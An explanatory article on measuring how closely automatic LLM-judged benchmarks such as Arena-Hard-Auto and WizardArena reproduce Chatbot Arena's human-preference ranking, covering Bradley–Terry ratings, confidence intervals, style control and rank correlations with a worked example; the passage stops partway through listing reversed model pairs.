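# Measuring how well an automatic benchmark reproduces a human-preference ranking of language models

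## What is compared when a benchmark is checked against human votes

An automatic benchmark for chat models ranks language models without human votes, using a fixed set of prompts and an automatic way of scoring the answers. Its makers usually defend it by showing that it puts models in nearly the same order as a ranking of those models built from human preferences, the human reference ranking. The usual reference is Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site opened in April 2023 as a research project at UC Berkeley. It was later renamed LMArena and then, as it announced in January 2026, Arena. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* shows models still joining in October 2026.

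The match between a benchmark and human votes tends to be reported as a single percentage. Several different statistics produce such percentages, and a reader has to know what went into both rankings to check one.

### Why developers want a stand-in for votes

Human votes accumulate slowly. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of 8,000 per model, with 1,000 to 2,000 arriving on a typical day. At that rate, a new model would need four to eight days to collect 8,000 votes even if every vote involved it. A developer in the middle of a training run wants to know by the next day which of several intermediate versions is best, and most of those versions will never appear on the Chatbot Arena site.

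Older tests with fixed right answers are cheap to run, but they measure something other than human preference. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared LLaMA-13B, a base model with no training in conversation, with a version of Vicuna-7B trained on a small set of chats. LLaMA-13B led 47.0 to 37.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. But when GPT-4 graded the two models' open-ended answers out of 10, LLaMA-13B averaged 2.61 and the Vicuna model 5.95. A developer who chose by MMLU would have picked the model that people don't enjoy talking to. A simple program can't grade open-ended answers either, because there is no reference answer to match them against.

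That leaves a language model as the grader, which saves a lot of money and time. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of evaluating one model on its benchmark at $20. WizardArena simulates Chatbot Arena with a language model in place of the voters. Its team estimated that sixteen graphics processors could generate and judge a million comparisons in nine days, and that Chatbot Arena had needed about a year for the same number.

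### How votes become ratings

Raw win rates would be a poor basis for a ranking, because models on the site face different opponents. A model that mostly meets weak rivals wins often. Chatbot Arena therefore fits a Bradley–Terry score to each model: an estimated strength, chosen so that differences in strength predict who wins a comparison. If models A and B have ratings R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub>, the predicted probability that a voter prefers A is

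$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Chiang and colleagues write the same formula with natural logarithms and without the 400. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains that the published ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of winning of about ten to one.

In June 2024, GPT-4o had a rating of 1266 and Llama-2-70B-Chat had a rating of 1097. This 169-point gap predicts that voters will prefer GPT-4o in about 73% of comparisons between the two (1/(1 + 10^(−169/400)) ≈ 0.73). A one-point gap predicts 50.1%, which is practically an even split.

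The formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 100 points to every model's rating changes no prediction, so the absolute level of a rating means nothing until someone fixes one model's rating at an agreed value.

The ratings are the set of numbers that would make the recorded votes most probable. *VisionArena* (2024), which applies the method to models that read images, describes it as a logistic regression. Each vote becomes a row with +1 for the model shown first, −1 for the model shown second and 0 for all others, and the regression predicts whether the first model won. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. The site shows some pairs far more often than others, mainly those where another vote would be most informative, so Chiang and colleagues weight the votes to correct for this imbalance.

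The Bradley–Terry method can also rank models that were never compared directly. Suppose A beats B three times in four, and B beats C three times in four. Each result gives odds of three to one, and the method multiplies them, so A should beat C at nine to one, or 90% of the time. This assumes that one number per model is enough, which rules out the possibility that C does unusually well against A in particular. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists two further conditions: an unbiased sample of comparisons, and a chain of matches linking every model to every other.

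Until December 2023 the site used Elo's own updating rule, which adjusts the ratings after each game and so gives recent games more weight. That suits chess players, whose strength changes over time, but a language model with fixed weights has constant strength. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the group that then ran the site, gives this as a reason for the switch to Bradley–Terry. Because Bradley–Terry treats each model's strength as constant, the group also began to rate different versions of a commercial model separately, and GPT-4's March and June 2023 versions were 49 points apart. Many papers still label Bradley–Terry scores "Elo".

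### How a judge's verdicts become scores

Most automatic chat benchmarks replace the human voter with a language model, called the judge, which either scores a single answer or picks the better of two. Zheng and colleagues point out that both designs have weaknesses. Single scores can miss small differences between two good answers, and they may change if someone replaces the judge. Pairwise comparisons are more stable, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of models.

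MT-Bench, which the same paper introduced, uses single scores. It has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics, and each question has a follow-up. GPT-4 grades every answer out of 10, and a model's score is the average over the 160 answers.

AlpacaEval has about 800 prompts and reports a win rate against a baseline model, again judged by a language model. Judges tend to favour long answers, so version 2.0 uses a regression to remove the advantage of length alone.

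Arena-Hard-Auto, the benchmark of Li and colleagues, uses 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena users. To limit the number of comparisons as models are added, it compares every model with a single anchor model. With 32 models, this takes 31 comparisons instead of the 496 needed to cover every pair. In the 2024 version, the anchor was GPT-4-0314 and the usual judge was GPT-4-Turbo. The judge sees both answers to a prompt and rates its preference on a five-step scale from much better to much worse. It judges each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, because position also affects judges' preferences, so each model receives 1,000 judgments. A heavy defeat lowers a model's score more than a narrow one. A Bradley–Terry fit turns the judgments into strengths, and the published score converts each strength back into a win rate against the anchor. GPT-4-0314 therefore scores exactly 50, while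 Claude 3 Opus scored 60.4 and Llama-2-70B-Chat 11.6.

Using a single anchor model needs fewer comparisons, but every score then depends on how a model fares against that one opponent. WizardArena instead compares all 496 pairs among 32 models, as Chatbot Arena does in principle.

### The bootstrap and the 95% interval

A rating rests on a limited sample of votes or judgments, and another sample would have given a slightly different number. The bootstrap estimates how different by recomputing the score on many random resamples of the data. For a site with 200,000 votes it goes like this:

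1. Draw 200,000 votes at random from the real ones, putting each back after drawing it. Some votes turn up twice or more, others not at all.
2. Fit the ratings again on this new set and write down every model's rating.
3. Do this 100 times, so that each model has 100 ratings.
4. Put a model's 100 ratings in order and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. What remains is its 95% interval.

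A benchmark does the same with the judge's verdicts. Papers usually print the interval as margins, so 1246 (+4/−7) means a rating of 1246 with an interval from 1239 to 1250. The two margins can differ. Models with few votes have wide intervals.

Two models form a separated pair if their 95% intervals do not overlap. In June 2024, GPT-4o's interval from Chatbot Arena votes ran from 1262 to 1270 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 1239 to 1250, so they were a separated pair. Gemini 1.5 Pro's interval ran from 1231 to 1240, overlapping Claude's by one point, so by this rule the votes did not establish which of those two ranked higher.

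The bootstrap is one of several ways to calculate an interval. Chiang and colleagues also tried a statistical formula called the "sandwich" estimate, and preferred it because it gave narrower intervals on large samples. On simulated votes, where they knew the true strengths, the intervals contained those strengths about as often as they should. The site's current code, published by LMArena as a package named Arena-Rank, still fits Bradley–Terry scores but calculates the intervals by formula, largely for speed. Since November 2025 the leaderboard has also used the intervals to give each model a best and a worst possible rank. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of its own. Among the models in the table below, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have ranked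 second or third.

An interval computed by resampling a judge's verdicts covers only sampling variation, so it doesn't show how much a score would change with a different judge. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, Arena-Hard-Auto gave Yi-34B-Chat a score of 23.1, with an interval from 21.5 to 24.9. When the benchmark's developers used Claude 3 Opus as the judge instead, the score was 46.6.

### The data of the running example

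The worked example for the statistics that follow uses ratings published in *Arena Learning* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced WizardArena. The paper lists 32 models, 23 of which have ratings from both Chatbot Arena and WizardArena. The other nine belong to the team's WizardLM family.

The Chatbot Arena ratings come from English-language votes as of June 2024. The WizardArena ratings use 2,000 prompts, half picked for variety and half for difficulty. Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged the answers in pairs, scoring both from 1 to 10 in both orders, and the answer with the higher score won. Each rating is the median of 100 bootstrap rounds. The table gives the ends of each interval where the paper prints margins.

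| Model | Chatbot Arena rating | 95% interval | WizardArena rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1266 | 1262–1270 | 1395 | 1391–1400 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1246 | 1239–1250 | 1384 | 1380–1390 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1235 | 1231–1240 | 1377 | 1372–1382 |
| GPT-4-1106-Preview | 1232 | 1228–1235 | 1374 | 1371–1378 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1227 | 1224–1230 | 1357 | 1353–1363 |
| Command R+ | 1163 | 1159–1167 | 1337 | 1333–1343 |
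| Claude 3 Haiku | 1158 | 1155–1162 | 1342 | 1336–1346 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 1135 | 1131–1138 | 1321 | 1316–1327 |
| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat | 1109 | 1104–1113 | 1283 | 1279–1289 |
| Starling-LM-7B-Beta | 1108 | 1103–1113 | 1272 | 1266–1276 |
| WizardLM-70B-v1.0 | 1098 | 1092–1105 | 1169 | 1164–1174 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 1097 | 1093–1102 | 1100 | 1100–1100 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-70B | 1091 | 1081–1099 | 1157 | 1151–1161 |
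| Vicuna-33B | 1086 | 1081–1092 | 1091 | 1086–1095 |
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mixtral-DPO | 1078 | 1070–1087 | 1114 | 1110–1119 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 1065 | 1055–1074 | 1045 | 1040–1050 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-67B-Chat | 1065 | 1055–1077 | 1000 | 995–1007 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 1061 | 1055–1066 | 1042 | 1038–1047 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 | 1052 | 1047–1057 | 981 | 976–986 |
| Zephyr-7b-alpha | 1040 | 1027–1057 | 939 | 934–943 |
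| Vicuna-13B | 1029 | 1024–1035 | 927 | 922–932 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 1017 | 1007–1026 | 924 | 918–928 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 1009 | 1002–1016 | 894 | 889–898 |

All of these models are long out of date, and their scores are only for illustration. The scores make a good example because both columns use an Elo-type scale and include intervals, and few papers print two such columns side by side.

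Some details of this table affect any calculation that uses it. Llama-2-70B-Chat has a WizardArena interval of zero width because Luo and colleagues fixed its rating at 1100 in every bootstrap round. The other intervals measure each model's distance from it, so they include its uncertainty. Llama-2-70B-Chat is not an anchor, since every model also played every other. OpenChat-3.5 and DeepSeek-LLM-67B-Chat tie at 1065 on Chatbot Arena. The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, is one of the 23 models, so it graded its own answers. The paper also labels GPT-3.5-Turbo inconsistently, giving the same ratings under 1106 in this table and 0613 elsewhere.

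Scores are spread over a much wider range on WizardArena, where the 23 models span 501 points, than on Chatbot Arena, where they span 257. The predicted win rate for GPT-4o against Llama-2-70B-Chat is 85% on WizardArena and 73% on Chatbot Arena. A plausible reason is that WizardArena's single judge applies one standard, while the different tastes of Chatbot Arena's thousands of visitors cancel each other out and pull the win rates towards 50%. The choice of prompts may also contribute. A statistic based only on the order of the models does not capture this difference in spread.

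### Three questions behind the word "agreement"

People who say that a benchmark agrees with human preferences may be answering any of three questions.

The benchmark and the human votes each give every model a rating, and the similarity of the two resulting rankings can be measured with Spearman's ρ or Kendall's τ. Spearman's ρ is the correlation between the two lists of ranks. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Both run from −1 to 1.

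Separability is the share of all model pairs whose confidence intervals on the benchmark do not overlap. Calculating it requires no human votes. A benchmark could rank every model correctly with intervals so wide that it separates none of them, or it could separate nearly all of them in the wrong order. In a milder example from the table, Chatbot Arena puts Command R+ five points ahead of Claude 3 Haiku, and WizardArena puts it five points behind. A comparison of the orders counts this as a disagreement, but the two models' intervals overlap in both columns, so neither ranking establishes which model is better.

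One comparison is whether the judge and people prefer the same answer when shown the same pair. Zheng and colleagues define this agreement as the probability that a randomly chosen human and the judge give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 judged answers on which Chatbot Arena's visitors had already voted. When both named a winner, they chose the same one 2,298 times and different ones 1,102 times, so they agreed about two-thirds of the time.

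A judge that agrees with people on only two out of three comparisons can still rank models correctly, and one that agrees more often can rank them wrongly. Say people prefer model A to model B on 600 prompts out of 1,000, and the judge disagrees with them on 300. If its errors fall at random, it reverses about 180 of A's wins and 120 of B's, so A still leads, by 540 to 460. If all 300 errors fall on prompts where people preferred A, perhaps because B's answers are longer and the judge favours longer answers, A loses by 300 to 700. The answer-level agreement is 70% in both cases. The ranking depends on whether the errors favour particular models, which the agreement rate alone does not show.

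### Where the measures come from

Until 2024, the usual check was a correlation between the two rankings, most often Spearman's ρ. In April of that year, LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, which introduced Arena-Hard-Auto, argued that this was too lenient because ρ ignores how uncertain each ranking is. Its example was MT-Bench, which correlated highly with Chatbot Arena even though most of its confidence intervals overlapped. Developers use a benchmark to choose between similar models, it argued, so a good overall order is little help if the benchmark can't distinguish models ranked next to each other.

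They proposed separability and a second measure, later named confidence agreement, which covers only the pairs of models that the human ranking separates. The benchmark scores +1 for each pair it separates in the same order, −1 for each pair it separates in the opposite order and 0 for each pair it cannot separate. Confidence agreement is the average of these scores. The post also borrowed the Brier score from weather forecasting, where greater confidence improves the score if the forecast comes true and worsens it if not. Li and colleagues restated all three measures in their paper, reported Kendall's τ alongside them, and advised that no single measure suffices.

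Luo and colleagues' WizardArena paper followed in July 2024 and used some of the same metrics under other names. It reports Spearman's ρ, confidence agreement (which it calls "human agreement with 95% CI") and separability (which it calls "differentiation"). The name "human agreement" is easy to misread, because the figure describes pairs of models, whereas the agreement figure in Zheng and colleagues describes verdicts on answers. The paper averages the three scores into a headline "consistency" with Chatbot Arena of 98.79%, although the differentiation score doesn't depend on human votes.

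## Choosing the human ranking to compare against

Chatbot Arena publishes many rankings, and a benchmark can match one closely and another much less. Anyone checking a benchmark therefore has to choose a leaderboard, a category of prompts and a date, and decide whether to remove the effect of writing style. Two papers can report different correlations for the same benchmark and the same models because these choices differed.

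### Leaderboard, category and date

By October 2026 Arena had separate leaderboards for text, images, video, web search, documents and coding. The text leaderboard is the right reference for a benchmark of written chat answers. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, would be a poor reference because it ranks models partly on what happens during a session, such as whether users download files or express disapproval.

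The text leaderboard is further divided by type of prompt. The Hard category covers about a third of all prompts, and the Expert category, added in November 2025, covers 5.5%. If the reference category resembles the benchmark's prompts, fewer disagreements will come from differences in the questions, so the comparison is a better test of the judge. But it supports a narrower claim, because a benchmark that reproduces the ranking on hard English prompts may not reproduce the ranking on everyday requests.

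Even the full set of prompts isn't a fair sample of what people ask language models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that the site limited prompts to 12,000 characters and that its users are disproportionately software developers. One released set of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

The date of the ranking matters because the mix of prompts changes. English made up over 80% of prompts in April 2023 and not much more than half by January 2025, while the Russian share rose from 1% to 15.7% between April 2023 and December 2024. A model that left the site early keeps a rating based on the older mix, so it is safer to use models that collected votes over the same period. It is also safer to save a dated copy of the ranking, because the site revises its methods and sometimes recalculates old scores.

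### Style control

Voters respond to how an answer looks as well as to what is in it. In August 2024 the site began to offer a second version of its ratings with the effect of length and formatting removed. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method, which adds a few terms to the Bradley–Terry regression:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

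Here β<sub>A</sub> and β<sub>B</sub> are the strengths of the two models. The four z terms measure how the two answers differ in length, headers, bold text and lists, and the γ coefficients measure how much each difference sways voters. The regression estimates the β and γ values together from the same votes. Each z starts as a relative difference:

$$\frac{\text{feature}_A - \text{feature}_B}{\text{feature}_A + \text{feature}_B}$$

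and is then normalised so that the coefficients are comparable. Dividing by the sum means that 520 tokens against 500 counts as a small difference (0.02), while 40 against 20 counts as a large one (0.33).

Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalisation gives each feature a standard deviation of one, being one standard deviation longer than its rival multiplies an answer's odds of winning by e<sup>0.249</sup>, or about 1.28, which is equivalent to 43 rating points. In the running example, GPT-4o is only 39 points ahead of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which ranks four places lower.

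Controlling for style moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th place to 10th, GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. First place did not change. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus only to 14th, while controlling for formatting alone moved it to 8th, so formatting accounted for more of the rise than its small coefficients suggest. The effects of length and formatting overlap because heavily formatted answers also tend to be long.

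Li and colleagues describe style control as a way to answer the question "What would the preference be if everyone has the same style?" The ordinary ranking shows which model visitors prefer with its usual style included, which may well be what a company choosing a chatbot for the public cares about. The style-controlled ranking is more useful to someone who wants to know which model gives better information, though the regression can only approximate an answer. If a model's answers are longer because they include good explanations of its reasoning, the regression attributes some of the benefit of those explanations to length. LMSYS acknowledged this limit, which comes from using votes on whatever answers the models happened to give.

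### Arena-Hard-Auto against four references

Li and colleagues compared Arena-Hard-Auto with several versions of the Chatbot Arena ranking, using the same 20 models each time. The last column shows how many of the 190 possible model pairs the benchmark and the voters put in opposite orders, calculated from each Kendall's τ.

| Human reference ranking | Arena-Hard-Auto scores | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ | Pairs in opposite order |
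|---|---|---|---|---|
| All English prompts | Standard | 93.2% | 80.0% | 19 |
| English hard prompts | Standard | 96.7% | 87.4% | 12 |
| English hard prompts, style-controlled | Standard | 94.9% | 85.3% | 14 |
| English hard prompts, style-controlled | Style-controlled | 98.6% | 93.7% | 6 |

The first three rows use the same kind of benchmark score, so the difference between 19 and 12 pairs ranked in opposite order comes from the choice of human votes. Removing the effect of style from the human ranking alone made the match slightly worse, because the judge's scores still rewarded style. Removing it from both reduced the number of opposite pairs to six.

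The "98.6% correlation" that people often quote for Arena-Hard-Auto comes from the last row. It applies to hard English prompts with style control applied to both rankings, but the paper's abstract gives the figure without these conditions, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* repeats it without them. Against all English prompts, with standard scores, the correlation was 93.2%. The 98.6% correlation is also easy to confuse with the benchmark's confidence agreement, which is 98.6% in the second and fourth rows.

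Which of two benchmarks looks better can depend on the reference. Against the human ranking for all English prompts, AlpacaEval 2.0 had a τ of 77.9% and MT-Bench 64.2%. Against the ranking for style-controlled hard prompts, AlpacaEval fell to 70.5% and MT-Bench rose to 77.9%. A developer who tries several references and reports only the best result will overstate the match, even if every number is correct. Choosing the reference before calculating the correlation prevents this, as does reporting the results for all of them.

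### Error in the human ranking

The human ranking also contains error because it comes from a limited number of votes. This error limits the correlation that even a perfect benchmark could be expected to reach.

A model's human rating H is the sum of T, the rating it would get from unlimited votes of the same kind, and e, the error from having fewer votes. Similarly, its benchmark score B is the sum of U, the score it would get from unlimited prompts and judgments, and an error f. If the errors are uncorrelated with each other and with T and U, the covariance of H and B equals the covariance of T and U. But the errors increase the variances of H and B, so the correlation between H and B is closer to zero than the correlation between T and U.

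The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variance that isn't error: r<sub>H</sub> = Var(T)/Var(H) for the human ratings and r<sub>B</sub> = Var(U)/Var(B) for the benchmark. Substituting these into the definition of a correlation gives

$$\text{Corr}(H,B) = \frac{\text{Cov}(T,U)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(H)\,\text{Var}(B)}} = \text{Corr}(T,U)\,\sqrt{r_H\, r_B} \;\le\; \sqrt{r_H\, r_B}$$

Measurement error lowers the observed correlation between two sets of scores, an effect statisticians call attenuation. Suppose the human ratings of a group of new models have a standard deviation of 25 points and 95% intervals of about ±20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10 points. The error variance is then about 104 of the total 625, so the reliability is 0.83. If the benchmark's reliability is 0.90, the highest observed correlation to expect is √(0.83 × 0.90) ≈ 0.86. An observed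 correlation of 0.80 would then imply a correlation of about 0.80/0.86 = 0.93 between the error-free scores.

In the running example, error of this kind hardly matters. The 23 Chatbot Arena ratings have a standard deviation of 78 points, and the average error variance implied by their intervals is only about 12, so their reliability is 0.998. WizardArena's is higher still. If the two columns correlate at less than about 0.99, a shortage of votes cannot be the main reason. Attenuation becomes important when models have similar ratings or few votes, as is often the case for new models at the top of a leaderboard.

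The formula is exact for the Pearson correlation between scores across a large population of models. It is only approximate for Spearman's ρ, and with 20 models an observed value can exceed the ceiling by chance.

### Estimating reliability by splitting the votes

Reliability can also be estimated directly from the votes, without relying on published intervals. The split-half method works as follows:

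1. Divide the votes at random into two halves. If some people voted many times, put all of a person's votes in the same half, so that the halves don't share anyone's habits.
2. Fit Bradley–Terry scores to each half separately.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores.
4. Repeat with other random splits and average the results.

The average, r<sub>half</sub>, is the reliability of a ranking built from half the votes. The full set has half the error variance, so its reliability is higher, by a rule known as the Spearman–Brown formula:

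$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2\,r_{\text{half}}}{1 + r_{\text{half}}}$$

A split-half correlation of 0.90, for example, gives a reliability of 0.95 for the full ranking. The same procedure works for a benchmark by splitting its prompts. Anyone can apply the procedure to Chatbot Arena with LMArena's released vote datasets and Arena-Rank package.

Splitting the votes reveals only errors that differ between the halves. If an error affects all the votes in the same way, both halves contain it and the ranking looks reliable.

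### Rankings that turn on a few votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the order at the top of the ranking. Because trying every combination would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the votes that contributed most, and refitted the ratings to confirm that the order had changed.

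On a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two votes changed the top model, and removing three changed one of the top five. In both of those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker model (ranked 43rd and 45th). Without those losses, it overtook GPT-4-0125-preview. Such an upset moves a Bradley–Terry score more than a loss to an equal does, because the estimated probability of a win was close to 1.

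MT-Bench's ranking was much more robust. Changing its top model required removing 92 of its 3,355 human votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert voters and carefully written questions may explain this. But the votes cover only six models, and wide gaps between those models would also make the ranking robust. A ranking can also be fragile without careless voting. In a dataset of 109,892 NBA games, removing 17 was enough to swap the top two teams.

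These results describe the worst case, because the method searches for the most damaging votes to remove. They don't show that a typical new sample of votes would change the order, which the bootstrap estimates. They also matter less for a correlation than for a claim about which model is best. Swapping the top two models in one of two identical rankings of 20 models lowers ρ by only 0.0015, but removing the same two votes could reverse a claim that a benchmark picks the same best model as Chatbot Arena's voters.

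Random voting does more damage to the ranking as a whole. Huang and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues, who replaced 10% of votes with random ones and saw two models move by up to five places. Since September 2025, Arena has removed the votes of users whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* argued that some of the error in the ranking favours particular companies. It drew on several sources covering two million votes, 243 models and 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025, and found that the site let some providers test several versions of a model under anonymous names and publish only one. Meta tested 27 versions in the months before releasing Llama 4.

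If a provider publishes whichever version scores highest, its rating will tend to be too high, because the top score is probably partly luck. The paper gives inconsistent estimates of this gain. In one place it is about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another it is about 50 points from testing 20. Arena replied that those numbers came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. Its own simulation, which started from real votes, showed a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

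A rough calculation supports the lower figure for versions that are equally good. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of 50 such ratings will on average be about 14 points (2.25 standard errors) too high. The larger gains in the paper's simulation require versions that differ in quality. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the Arena team, argues that such gains are legitimate because a benchmark ought to help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the version does better in general, but less convincing if it merely suits the site's voters.

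The researchers also submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, to the live site twice under different names. It received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena answered that the intervals overlapped, and the 17-point gap is only slightly more than the standard error of the difference. Both sides agree that the gap was noise, but a provider who can see both ratings can still benefit from the noise by publishing only the higher one. The software developer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first response didn't address this problem.

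Private testing can also mean that the human rating and the benchmark score are for different models. In April 2025 the site stated that Meta's Llama 4 entry had been "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta released a different model for download, so a researcher who benchmarked the download and compared its score with the site's rating would have been comparing two models with the same name.

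In another of the paper's experiments, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data, with 0%, 30% and 70% taken from Chatbot Arena. On the Arena-Hard-Auto prompts, its win rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly. Arena objected that no humans voted in this experiment, so it doesn't show that the training would have raised a Chatbot Arena rating. It does show that a developer with access to the site's data can raise a model's score on a benchmark built from the same source. Large companies had far more of that data than academic labs.

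The last major complaint concerns retired models. The paper counted 205 models that Arena had almost stopped showing to voters, while Arena's official list of retired models had 47. In a simulation with four models and two types of task, retiring one model before the mix of tasks changed was enough to alter the final ranking. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly, but neither labels nor the weighting that corrects for uneven pairings can supply the votes on newer prompts that these models lack.

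### The ranking in 2026

Arena has adopted some of the critics' proposals and rejected others. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's current policy, still lets providers test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately. If they then release a model, the site marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Scores for versions that are never made public stay private. When checking a benchmark, it makes sense to leave out models with preliminary scores, since luck in selection affects those most.

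An April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also let providers of public models choose a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before each conversation. This provision is not in the current version. A model might answer in a different style on a benchmark run without the same instructions.

Arena had begun turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two random models, and in May 2026 it started counting those votes too. These comparisons include earlier conversation and tend to involve longer, harder and more technical requests. Arena found two new biases in the votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the model the voter had just been talking to. Its regression now has a term for each bias, just as style control has terms for length and formatting.

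Style control appears to have become the default. In August 2025 the site announced that its search leaderboard would use ordinary Bradley–Terry scores while it studied how style affects search, which implies that other leaderboards did not use them. Today's default text ranking may therefore be a different kind of reference from the one used for most of the 2024 figures.

### When voters and judge share a bias

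A bias that only the judge has, such as a preference for its own model family, usually lowers the correlation with human votes. If the voters share the bias, the correlation rises, and a reader can't tell from the correlation alone whether the increase comes from shared bias or good judgment.

Suppose that quality and length vary independently across models, with equal variance, and that voters reward both equally. A judge that only counted words would produce scores unrelated to quality, but they would still correlate at 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with the human ratings. Split-half reliability wouldn't reveal this, because voters' preference for length affects both halves.

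Arena-Hard-Auto's judge does favor longer, more detailed answers. Li and colleagues told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to explain things in as much detail as possible, which raised its average answer from 606 tokens to 834 and its score from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary one 41.7. Length is far from the only thing that affects the scores, however. They also scored the models with a hypothetical judge that always picks the longer answer, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.40 with the real judge's. Style control lowered this to 0.23.

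Other features of an answer may have similar effects. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) added emoji and emotional tone to the regression on human votes. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and controlling for tone as well as style lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and Meta's experimental Llama 4 model. Length still had by far the largest coefficient. Controlling for these features in both the benchmark and the human ranking removes only the shared biases that someone has thought to measure.

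More worryingly, human and language-model judges may both put presentation ahead of accuracy. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to judge deliberately flawed answers. The judges rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared the preferences of language-model judges with more concrete measures of alignment and found no correlation. A close match with human votes is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark measures correctness, and a test with verifiable answers is a better check.

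An experiment could show whether length and formatting themselves affect preferences, which the regression cannot do. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials. If voters and the judge saw the same content at two lengths, any consistent preference for the longer version would be a preference for length itself.

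## Measuring the match of two rankings with Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ

A human reference ranking and a benchmark run on the same models give two lists of scores. Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ each reduce the two lists to one number, using only the order of the models. Unrelated orders give values around 0.

### Spearman's ρ

To calculate ρ, rank the models from best to worst in each list, then take the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. If there are n models, no ties, and model i's two ranks differ by d<sub>i</sub>, this simplifies to

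$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Models with equal scores each get the average of the ranks they would otherwise fill. In the running example, OpenChat-3.5 and DeepSeek-LLM-67B-Chat tie for places 16 and 17 on Chatbot Arena, so each gets a rank of 16.5.

Fourteen of the 23 models have the same rank on Chatbot Arena and WizardArena. These are the other nine:

| Model | Chatbot Arena rank | WizardArena rank | Squared difference |
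|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 12 | 14 | 4 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-70B | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| Vicuna-33B | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mixtral-DPO | 15 | 13 | 4 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 16.5 | 16 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-67B-Chat | 16.5 | 18 | 2.25 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 18 | 17 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 15.5, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 15.5}{23 \times 528} \approx 0.9923$$

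This reproduces the 99.23% that Luo and colleagues published. The short formula isn't exact when there are ties, but with a single tie the error is only in the sixth decimal place. Breaking the tie arbitrarily would change the result more, to 0.991 or 0.993 depending on which of the two models was ranked higher.

### Kendall's τ

Kendall's τ compares the models two at a time. Let C be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. Then

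$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Without ties, a τ of 0.80 means that the two rankings agree on the order of 90% of model pairs and disagree on 10%. The number of pairs on which they disagree, D, is also the minimum number of swaps between neighbours needed to turn one ranking into the other.

The 23 models form 253 pairs. WizardArena reverses five of them (the model that Chatbot Arena's voters preferred comes first):

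- Command R+ and Claude 3 Haiku
- Llama-2-70B-Chat and Tulu-2-DPO-70B
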